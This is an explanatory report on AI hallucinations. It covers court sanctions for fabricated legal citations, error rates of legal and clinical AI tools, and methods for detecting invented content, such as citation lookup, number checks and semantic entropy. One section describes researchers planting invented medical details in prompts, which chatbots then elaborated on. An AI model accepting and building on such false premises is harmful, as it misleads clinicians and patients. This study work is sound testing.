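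The fine was lenient, as Rothstein-Youakim acknowledges in a survey of other sanctions. A federal appeals court imposed $15,000 in sanctions in a 2026 case, and a federal court in Alabama ordered a lawyer to pay $55,597 in the other side's fees. An Oregon court charged a lawyer $500 per false citation, and twice as much whenever the lawyer misquoted a source or misstated the law. At those rates, Keefe's opening brief alone could have cost him more than $30,000. The Oregon rates are higher for misusing a real case than for inventing one, which makes sense if misuse is harder to find.

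In a Mississippi lawsuit, both sides filed briefs citing several authorities that the court could not locate. The lawyer Tom Withers III had sued the city of Aberdeen for breach of contract. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who admitted to using AI without verifying its output, and a local lawyer who had signed without reviewing the brief. Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four on June 8, 2026, and ordered them to pay between $1,000 and $3,500 each, as reported in ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. According to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*, the court would dismiss Withers's case unless, within two months, he found new counsel or said that he would represent himself.

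An adversarial system relies on each side to catch the other's mistakes, and the judge is there if both fail. Sometimes the judge fails too:

- In a Georgia murder case, a prosecutor's brief cited non-existent cases, and the trial court used that brief to deny the convicted woman a new trial. The state's Supreme Court vacated the denial and suspended the prosecutor from practicing before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026).
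- In a California dispute over custody of a dog named Kyra, two invented cases made their way into the trial court's own order. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) recounts that the lawyer on the losing side first pointed this out during the appeal, after the opposing lawyer had cited the same two cases again.

The problem also occurs outside the United States. On November 13, 2026, the President of the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing anyone before the court for two years. The court's *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026) lists invented cases, invented paragraphs in genuine judgments, and genuine judgments that were irrelevant or plainly contradicted the lawyer's argument. The judges found that a cursory check of HUDOC, the court's free online database, would have revealed many of the errors.

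The heaviest sanction fell on a client. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, the defendant's lawyer filed false citations, then obscured and repeated the errors when challenged. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the court entered a default judgment, so the defendant lost without a decision on the merits.

### What the count of cases can show

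Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, when eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) noted the acceleration. The count reached 1,545 on June 4, 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). On October 10, 2026, it was 2,184, including 1,492 cases in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill.

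As a rough estimate from these dates, the database grew by just under three cases a day in the second half of 2025, then by five a day both from then until June 2026 and from June until October. The total is still climbing quickly, but the daily rate of recorded cases seems to have stopped rising.

It is less clear whether the pace reflects more fabrications or better detection. eDiscovery Today argues that better detection alone would also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is only partly convincing, because judges and opposing lawyers examine new filings and have little reason to reopen old ones, so greater vigilance would mostly increase the count of recent cases.

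Charlotin says his list covers decisions in cases where generative AI produced false content, plus some, at his discretion, where a party alleged the use of AI and nobody confirmed it. It does not cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court, because a filing is included only if somebody noticed the error and a judge wrote about it. If nobody had looked up the two cases in the California dog dispute, the order that relied on them would look like any other order.

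The database's 2,184 cases also cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI over the same period. The count could rise while the rate falls, if use is growing faster than the count. National lists have the same limitation, including Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, whose hundred cases include suspected ones.

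A minority of the American entries involve lawyers. Rothstein-Youakim counted 497 cases involving attorneys in August, which is about a third of the American total two months later. Most of the rest presumably involve people who represent themselves and may have no access to a commercial legal database.

The mix of errors is probably skewed too, because fabricated cases are the easiest errors to detect. Anyone who looks for one will fail to find it. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most frequent type of error among incidents up to December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. But in the Florida filings, where judges read the cited cases closely, misused real cases far outnumbered invented ones.

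### Legal research tools with retrieval

Companies that sell legal research tools have tried to solve the problem by retrieving real cases and statutes from databases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these commercial tools on 202 legal questions, with GPT-4 without retrieval as a comparison. Some questions contained a false premise, such as one that asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority.

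They counted a response as hallucinated if it was wrong about the law or if it cited a source that did not support its claim. The second condition matters because lawyers use these tools to find authorities, and a correct statement is no use to them in court if the cited source does not support it.

| Tool | Company | Hallucinated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | LexisNexis | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Thomson Reuters | 17% |
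| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Thomson Reuters | 33% |
| GPT-4, no retrieval | OpenAI | 43% |

The first two tools have the same rate but are not equally useful. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, either declining to answer or giving no support for what it said, so it avoided many errors by answering less. The comparison with GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products also differ in their instructions and possibly in the underlying model. Still, the figures show that access to real cases did not make the tools "hallucination-free", a term some vendors had used in their marketing.

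The tests date from 2024, and both the models and the products have changed since. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites the range of 17% to 33%, and adds a 2026 court case, *United States v. Farris*. The defense lawyer, Howe, had used CoCounsel, an AI tool made for lawyers. A member of his staff uploaded documents from the trial court, CoCounsel drafted the opening brief, and Howe worked on the draft for six hours. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* reports that the brief contained three quotations that do not appear in the cited sources, and that Howe's briefs misrepresented two real rulings. One brief cannot show how often CoCounsel errs, but it does show that errors can remain even when a lawyer uses a specialized product and works on the draft for hours.

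The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has used Magesh and colleagues' distinction between fabrications, which are cases or quotations that do not exist, and inaccuracies, in which a real authority does not support the statement it is cited for. Fabrications are more notorious, but the court considers inaccuracies potentially more dangerous in the long run because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them.

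### A mechanical check on citations

A program can do much of the checking these lawyers neglected without a language model. For example, Keefe's reply brief cited an invented case, *Board of Regents v. Wilson*, 365 So. 2d 213 (Fla. 1st DCA 1979). The citation points to page 213 of volume 365 of the *Southern Reporter*, second series, and to a decision of Florida's First District Court of Appeal. A rule-based checker would test it in four steps.

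1. Extract the citation. Because the format is fixed, a pattern such as "number, reporter abbreviation, number" finds nearly all of them in the text.
2. Look up the volume and page in a database of decisions.
3. Compare the name, court and year in the brief with those in the database. This step is needed because an invented case may borrow the volume and page of a real one.
4. Match the quotations. The program takes each passage in quotation marks, cuts it at any ellipsis, sets aside words in square brackets (which mark the lawyer's own changes) and searches the decision for what remains, word for word.

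*Board of Regents v. Wilson* fails at the second or third step. The fourth step catches a quotation about "fundamental error" that Keefe attributed to page 239 of *Hart Properties v. Slack*, a real case that does not contain it. The same method works for the invented paragraphs in the Strasbourg filing, because that court numbers the paragraphs of its judgments.

The checker will also flag some good citations, which lowers its recall. Parties' names have many accepted abbreviations, and new or unpublished decisions may be missing from the database. The New Mexico contempt order is one example, since the court did not select it for publication in the state's official reports. A person should therefore review any citation that fails before it is rejected.

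A program that searches the full text of a database for a case's name can mistake a fake case for a real one. Courts name the fake cases when they punish lawyers for citing them, so a search for the fake case *Board of Regents v. Wilson* will now find a genuine Florida opinion that mentions it. The program has to check that the database has an entry for the case itself.

The Florida court's account of the errors in Keefe's filings allows a rough estimate of how many the first three steps would catch. At least 31 of the 46 errors involve real cases, which a lookup accepts if the citation details are correct. Lookup would then miss at least 67% of the errors. It could miss as many as 98%, because the opinion names only one invented case. Quotation matching would catch some of the errors that lookup misses, but the opinion gives only samples of the errors, so the number is uncertain. In *Farris*,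 the reported errors are three false quotations and two misrepresented rulings. Lookup would have caught none of these, while quotation matching would have caught the three false quotations.

These two filings drew sanctions, so they do not show the checker's general error rate, but they illustrate that the rate depends on the generator. A chatbot without retrieval invents cases, which a lookup detects. A tool with retrieval mostly starts from real cases, so a larger share of its remaining errors will be misreadings, which a lookup does not detect. A law firm that switches to the better tool may have fewer errors in total, but its citation checker may catch a smaller fraction of them.

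### Why a misdescribed case passes

Keefe's citation of the houseboat case is wrong because the case does not support the sentence it is cited for, and the specification has no rule that checks for this. The case exists, the volume and page are right, and the brief can describe the case without quoting it, so every field that the program compares is correct.

| Error | Lookup | Quotation matching |
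|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Caught | No text to compare |
| Real case, invented quotation | Passes | Caught |
| Real case, described wrongly in the lawyer's words | Passes | Passes |
| Real case, accurate quotation taken out of context | Passes | Passes |

The last row covers, for example, a quotation of a sentence in which the judge sets out a party's argument before rejecting it. The quotation matches the opinion word for word, but the court held the opposite.

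A cruder rule, which checks whether the cited opinion contains the name of the doctrine, can catch some of these. Keefe repeatedly cited *Maciejewski v. Holland*, a two-page opinion, on the doctrine of ratification, and the bank's lawyers pointed out that the word "ratification" does not appear in it. A program could run the same search. But the rule would flag good citations to opinions that discuss the doctrine under another name, and it would accept any case that uses the right word but reaches the opposite conclusion. The judgments that contradicted the Romanian lawyer's argument may well have used the same terms.

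Someone has to read a case to find out whether it supports a proposition. An LLM judge can do so quickly, but it may misread the case just as the generator did. The Florida court took a more practical approach and ordered Keefe to file a copy of every case he had cited, with the exact passage supporting each proposition highlighted. A program can confirm that a highlighted passage appears in the decision. A person then has to judge one paragraph instead of a whole opinion, and a lawyer who cannot find anything to highlight learns that the citation is bad.

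Tools exist for the mechanical part of verification. One is Charlotin's automated reference checker, Pelaikan, which is meant to find hallucinations before a document reaches the court. Courts have so far relied more on requiring signers to vouch for their citations. Since June 15, 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Florida represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", and judges may impose sanctions if that is untrue. Insurance Journal (2026) notes that the rule applies to people who represent themselves as well as to attorneys, and that several local courts in Florida had already begun to require disclosure of AI use.

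A certification makes it easier to punish a bad filing but does not verify its contents. Florida's older rule already required lawyers to certify that they had read the document and that good grounds supported it, and Keefe signed under that rule. The two local lawyers in Mississippi also signed briefs they had not reviewed. A court could instead run the lookup when a document arrives and return it at once if a citation fails. That would save work for the judges in cases like *Board of Regents v. Wilson*, though they would still have to read the houseboat case.

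None of these checks would have caught the errors in Aarons's brief, because the two precedents he misrepresented are real and the invented witnesses and testimony are not citations. The equivalent check compares the brief with the trial record, much as a checker for clinical notes can trace each number to the patient's chart. A search of the witness list would have exposed Officer Amarillo and the three other invented witnesses in seconds. Catching the false testimony attributed to the Stantons and Mariah Chavez would have required comparing it with what each of them said on the stand. That comparison depends on an accurate transcript, and Aarons had worked from a computer-generated one. Cole reports that court reporters have also begun to submit records with AI-generated errors.

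## Invented findings in clinical notes and medical advice

When a language model summarizes a consultation or a patient's chart, there is a record to check the summary against, as there was with Aarons's trial transcript. Researchers can compare each sentence with that record and so count faithfulness errors more exactly than in most fields. The software is already in wide use. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, Yost, Callas and colleagues (2026) cite American Medical Association figures showing that the share of physicians who use AI in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026, though this includes tools for scheduling and paperwork. They also note that no guideline requires anyone to assess how often such a tool hallucinates.

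### A count by sentence

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 clinical notes containing 12,999 sentences. The notes came from 18 experiments of 25 notes each. In most of the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations, with a different prompt or procedure each time.

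Two doctors compared each note with its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and marked an omission for each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note didn't cover. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences, or 1.47%, and rated 84 of them major. Asgari and colleagues sort the 191 into four types:

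- Fabrications (43%) add something that nobody mentioned.
- Negations (30%) deny a relevant fact, so that the note contradicts the conversation.
- Contextual errors (17%) mix up unrelated topics.
- Causal errors (10%) give a cause for a condition when nobody in the consultation gave one.

Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that tells colleagues and the patient what to do next.

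The notes also omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are the more dangerous kind of error, because 44% of them were major, compared with 17% of omissions. That is true of a single error, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Major omissions are also harder to notice, because a doctor may stop at a strange sentence but sees no sign in the note that an allergy is missing.

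### What changing the prompt did

The number of errors depended heavily on the instructions. The table gives the counts for four of the experiments, each with 25 notes.

| Procedure | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt, revised | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List of facts first, then the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Form with fixed fields, final version | 2 | 0 | 54 |

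The first prompt included a statement that every decision was "life or death". The revised prompt omitted this and gave more specific directions to include all important negative findings (such as the absence of a fever) and any quantities mentioned, and to write "unknown" where the transcript did not give the status of a problem.

In the third procedure, the model broke the transcript down into a list of short facts, then wrote the note from that list. This produced six times as many major hallucinations as the first prompt, possibly because the second step no longer used the conversation, so mistakes in the list carried over into the note.

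Electronic health records need the form with fixed fields. An early version had 61 major omissions, which better instructions reduced to zero.

With only 25 notes per experiment, a fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be due to chance. The fall in omissions is larger and more convincing, but several instructions changed at once, so we can't tell which helped. The overall rate of 1.47% is an average over good and bad procedures, and the fact-list experiment alone produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The model dates from 2023, the patients were actors or the equivalent, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product supplied the first prompts.

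In one of the experiments, notes that clinicians wrote from transcripts had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

### Why published rates differ so much

Reported hallucination rates for medical summaries run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of this kind. Some of that range comes from the unit of counting. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study had 29 sentences on average. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated and the errors fall independently, the chance that a note contains at least one is

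1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%

The true share of notes with errors was probably somewhat lower, because some procedures produced notes with several errors each. Still, an error rate that seems negligible per sentence can mean an error in every third or fourth note.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers compared GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits with the doctors' original notes. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report that 42% of the summaries contained a hallucination, 47% left out something clinically relevant and 33% had no errors. GPT-4 added follow-up visits to specialists that nobody had arranged, and left out findings such as a heart murmur. It also filled gaps where words had been redacted from the record, in one case with "headache". Most of these errors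 were individually unlikely to do much harm.

Newer models invent less but still leave things out. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro by Grolleau and colleagues, which found hallucinations in 2 of 100 clinical summaries and omissions in 25. The comparison with the GPT-4 study is rough because the tasks and reviewers differ. If the pattern holds, a checker that tests only what a summary contains will miss a growing share of the errors.

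### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note. Errors can enter during transcription or drafting, and transcription errors are harder to trace. If the speech-recognition software inserts a symptom that nobody mentioned and the note repeats it, a checker that compares the note with the transcript will accept it. The mistake can be found only by checking the recording or asking someone who was in the room and remembers what was said.

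We know less about AI scribes in daily use than about models in experiments. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for two months in 2024 to produce 7,545 notes, but rated only 356 of them (under 5%) for errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of the technology, describes the evidence as mixed. AI-drafted notes score well for organization and thoroughness, and reviewers often prefer them, but the notes can contain hallucinations and omissions serious enough to change a patient's care. Reviewers' preference for a better-organized note is therefore weak evidence that the note is accurate.

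### False details planted in the question

The source can also be wrong. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, wrote 300 prompts styled as clinical notes, each with one invented detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a sign called "cardiac spiral sign". They gave the prompts to six chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1.

HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* reports that the chatbots accepted and elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. One answer described "Helkand Disease", which does not exist, as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhea and poor absorption of food. Omar and colleagues then added a warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. According to EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*, this reduced the average error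 rate from 66% to 44%. The warning prevented only a third of the errors, though Omar describes the improvement as dramatic.

These rates don't measure how often a chatbot misleads a doctor in practice, because the models are no longer current and few doctors ask about tests that don't exist. But real charts do contain typing errors and misheard words, and Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* warns that one misleading phrase can produce a confident, wrong answer.

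Checking the output against the source also cannot catch a planted detail, because the source contains it. "Serum neurostatin" appears in the prompt, but no such test exists. The question about Sherlock Holmes's address involves the same conflict between the prompt and the real world. Looking the test up in a standard list of laboratory tests would expose the error, but it would not help if the chart named a real test and gave the wrong result.

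### Do doctors catch the errors?

Hospitals usually rely on the doctor who signs the note to correct it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that an audit of 50 drafts found one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors each turned that draft into a finished note. Five removed the false procedures, and the least experienced left them in.

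The audit also found six omissions. When the same doctors wrote up those six cases by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes, which suggests that most of the omitted items were not critical.

Wrong diagnostic advice is harder to catch than an invented splint. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of such advice in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with the usual references. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the doctors and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

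Three physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points for the most likely diagnosis.

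These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because three of the six cases in the flawed group contained no error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the flawed group scored about 28 points lower on the others. Using the advice was also optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy with flawed advice fell below the level they reached unaided.

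Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The 30% error rate in the later suggestions is probably far higher than a hospital would tolerate. A lower rate would cause less harm overall, but it would also give radiologists less reason to become suspicious.

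Doctors don't always follow a model's suggestions. Artsi and colleagues describe a trial in which 50 physicians did no better with a language model than without one, although the model alone scored about 90%. Following bad advice and ignoring good advice are both failures to tell the two apart, which is hard when both are written in the same confident prose.

*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* notes that physicians do not reliably catch transcription errors, and suggests that they write the note themselves and have the model review it. Physicians then have to think through the case before seeing the model's version. However, this gives up much of the time that an AI scribe saves, which is the main reason to buy one.

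### Tracing every number to an input

A program can do part of the checking. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes MedROAD V3, a monitoring system for cardiac intensive care that has so far run only on past patients' records. Every five minutes, it estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the system sends the score and the five factors that influenced it most to Anthropic's Claude, which writes a three-sentence alert for the doctor. Each factor comes with a SHAP value, a number showing how much it raised (plus) or lowered (minus) the score.

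Before the alert reaches the chart, a rule-based checker tests whether every number in it comes from the input:

1. Extract all the numbers in the alert.
2. Look for each one among the values that Claude received, allowing for rounding and for decimals restated as percentages.
3. Divide the number of matches by the total. If the result is below 0.90, discard the alert and fill in a fixed template instead.

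In Boulanger's worked example, the risk score is 0.843 and the threshold is 0.72. The factors include lactate (+0.383), average heart rate (+0.221) and the rate of change of blood pressure (−0.412). Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Claude's alert gave the score and the threshold, named lactate and heart rate as the main causes, and recommended an urgent examination. Both numbers in the alert were in the input, so the alert scored 1.0 and passed.

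Now suppose Claude had added that the patient's lactate was 6.1 mmol/L. The input describes lactate as elevated but gives no measurement, so 6.1 has no match. Only two of the three numbers match, so the alert scores 0.67 and the checker discards it. The checker would discard it even if the laboratory had measured 6.1, because the model was not given that result.

A correct number can pass the check even when the text misstates its meaning, as happened with the fixed template. Given the same data, the template listed the change in blood pressure (−0.412) and lactate (+0.383) as the main drivers of the high risk. All four numbers in the text were in the input, so it also scored 1.0. But the minus sign means that the blood-pressure trend lowered the estimated risk. The template had selected the two values with the largest magnitude, regardless of sign. It also described the trend as "reduced",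 which a doctor could easily take to mean that the patient's blood pressure was falling.

Mistakes in the input can also pass verification. The code that prepared the prompt labeled every change in a laboratory value as "rising", so Claude received a falling level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, as a rising one. The prompt also listed all five factors as "physiological drivers", although in 65% of the alerts that Boulanger sampled, the strongest factor was not a measurement of the patient. Often it was the time since admission, or that nobody had ordered a lactate test. Boulanger has since corrected the labels but has not repeated the evaluation.

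Of the 180 alerts in that evaluation, the number rule and a second check on format accepted 173 and wrongly rejected 7. Three alerts failed because they mentioned "the next 12 h", and 12 was not on the list of supplied values. The other four failed the format check, which bans demographic terms, because of the word "white" in "white blood cell count".

An earlier version of the number rule would have rejected Claude's alert in the worked example. The alert repeated the patient's case reference, pt-c5ec64213962, and the program read it as the numbers 5, 642, 139 and 62. Only two of the six numbers matched, so the score was 0.33.

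The checker has yet to catch a real fabrication, so its false-positive rate is unknown. No clinician reviewed the 173 accepted alerts for errors. Boulanger says that the rule limits invented numbers but does not show whether an alert is clinically correct. A researcher could measure how well the rule limits invented numbers with little effort, by altering numbers in good alerts and counting how many the checker stops, much as Omar and colleagues planted false details in prompts.

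The rule also becomes weaker as the input grows. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* reviews a study in which GPT-4 invented 3 scores and LLaMA-2 invented 27 on the MMSE, a common test of memory and thinking. MMSE scores are whole numbers from 0 to 30, and a long chart contains many such numbers in dates, doses and ages. An invented score of 24 would pass if the patient had an appointment on the 24th. To prevent this, the checker has to identify the number as an MMSE score and compare it only with the MMSE field.

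Many clinical errors involve no number. Asgari and colleagues classed 57% of the hallucinations they counted as negations, contextual errors or invented causes, most of which a note can express entirely in words. The phrase "no chest pain" passes the number rule even if the patient reported chest pain. Every omission also passes, because the rule checks only values that appear in the note.

The rule also misses a dangerous drug recommended without a dose. Hospitals already have databases of drugs that are unsafe together, a different rule-based tool for part of that problem. Artsi and colleagues cite a comparison on real patients' medication lists in which the standard method, using three such databases, found 280 clinically relevant interactions and GPT-4 found 80.

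## Detecting invented answers by comparing several samples

The checks on citations, testimony and clinical numbers compare a model's output with an outside source, such as a database or a patient's chart. Many questions come with no such source. If someone asks a chatbot which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a program has no transcript or list of supplied values to search for the reply. The program can instead send the model the same question several times. A model that lacks the fact often gives a different answer each time, and the program can measure that disagreement without any rule about which answer is correct.

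The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). It is meant to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked about sotorasib with identical instructions sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

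### From ten samples to a number

1. Ask the model the question ten times, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to differ. One more answer, with the randomness turned almost off, serves as the reply the user would see.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Compute the entropy H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the share of the answers in group c.
4. Refuse to answer if H is above a chosen threshold.

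The entropy is called "semantic" because the answers are grouped by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer despite their different wording. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be true. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "KRAS G12C" entails "a form of KRAS", but not the reverse, so they go into different groups.

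Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. Then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Nine matching answers and one outlier give an entropy H of 0.33 nats, and ten different answers give the maximum, ln 10 or 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, divides H by this maximum so that the score runs from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the system would answer despite the single outlier but refuse when the answers split 5-3-2. If all ten answers agree, H is 0 and the system answers, even if all ten are wrong.

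Checking ten samples is much more reliable than checking two. If a model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two samples agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A two-sample check like the one Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA would accept the model's answer to this question more than a third of the time. Ten samples would all agree about once in a thousand tries.

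The method described here counts each sample equally. The standard version weights each sample by the probability the model assigned to it, but not every company discloses these probabilities. The two versions perform about equally well.

Grouping can also cause the detector to flag a correct answer. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. Both answers were correct, but the year alone does not entail the full date, so the detector put them in separate groups and the score was high.

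### Results on the models of 2023

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple math word problems. Some of these datasets supply a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers withheld the passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

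They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin flip 0.5. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy scored 0.790. The three main alternatives were almost level with one another:

- Entropy computed over wordings instead of meanings scored 0.691.
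- A method called P(True) scored 0.698. It shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true.
- A classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.687, and did worse still when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

A gain of about nine points is substantial, but at an AUROC of 0.79 the detector still ranks the pair wrongly about one time in five. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, so it does not give a system's precision or recall at a particular threshold.

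Longer texts need extra steps because two accurate versions can cover different facts. One biography may discuss a person's family while another discusses their career. For GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, the researchers split the text into 150 claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the program computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method again beat the alternatives overall, though P(True) did slightly better once the system had rejected the riskiest 20% of claims.

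### Newer models and harder tasks

Later tests show that the result depends heavily on the task. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used semantic entropy as a baseline on two Llama 3 models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

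| Year of test | Task | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Short answers, five datasets | 0.79 |
| 2025 | Trivia questions | 0.81 and 0.91 |
| 2025 | Long factual answers | 0.71 and 0.72 |
| 2025 | Long medical answers | 0.60 and 0.65 |
| 2026 | Question answering, eight datasets | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| 2026 | Summaries of news articles | 0.52 to 0.56 |

On short trivia questions, the method worked at least as well on the newer models as on the old ones, but on summaries it was barely better than chance. *BEACON* (2026) combines 31 signals into one detector. On its benchmark, semantic entropy alone likewise scored only 0.595, while the best run of the combined detector scored 0.825.

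The 2026 tests differed from the original. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten, and their question-answering datasets include multiple-choice questions and questions with a passage to read. A model that misreads a passage may well misread it the same way each time, and then its samples agree. Even so, perplexity, a simpler measure, did better on the same questions, scoring 0.67 to 0.76. It measures how improbable an answer's words are under the model that produced them, and it needs only one sample.

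None of these models is close to the best current models in capability. The closest evidence for stronger models comes from Kalai and colleagues' two-sample check, which caught a much larger share of GPT-5's wrong answers than of Claude Opus 4.5's.

### Probes on internal activity

Sampling ten extra answers also multiplies the computation needed for every reply. Developers can avoid this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a network's output from the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a text. To build a semantic entropy probe, they compute the entropy for a set of training questions by sampling several answers to each, then train the probe to predict it from a single answer.

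In Li and colleagues' tests, these probes scored 0.65 to 0.81 on question answering and beat semantic entropy on three of the four models, which is surprising because they were trained to imitate it. One possible reason is that five samples give a noisy estimate of entropy, and a probe fitted to many such estimates averages out some of the noise. However, the advantage may not be reliable. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that such probes scored between 0.49 and 0.67 across six datasets on a larger Llama model.

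Other probes learn from answers that someone has labeled right or wrong. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to use such labels. It proves that a detector trained only on correct statements faces a problem known to be very hard, while one also trained on labeled errors can eventually succeed. The result does not establish how many labels that takes, or whether labels from one subject help in another.

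Hallucination detectors often fail on data unlike the data they were trained on. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained a simple probe on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions that models wrote from supplied documents. The probe scored 0.80 on new examples from RAGTruth but only 0.51 on SQuAD, a different set of questions.

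A shortcut in the data explains much of this. One of RAGTruth's three tasks is to turn structured data into prose, and LLaMA 2 hallucinated in 86% of its outputs on that task, compared with about half on the other two. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that labels every output of that task a hallucination and every other output correct. Without using the answer itself, the rule scored 0.71, about the same as two published probes. A probe can also learn to recognize the task, but that is useless on SQuAD.

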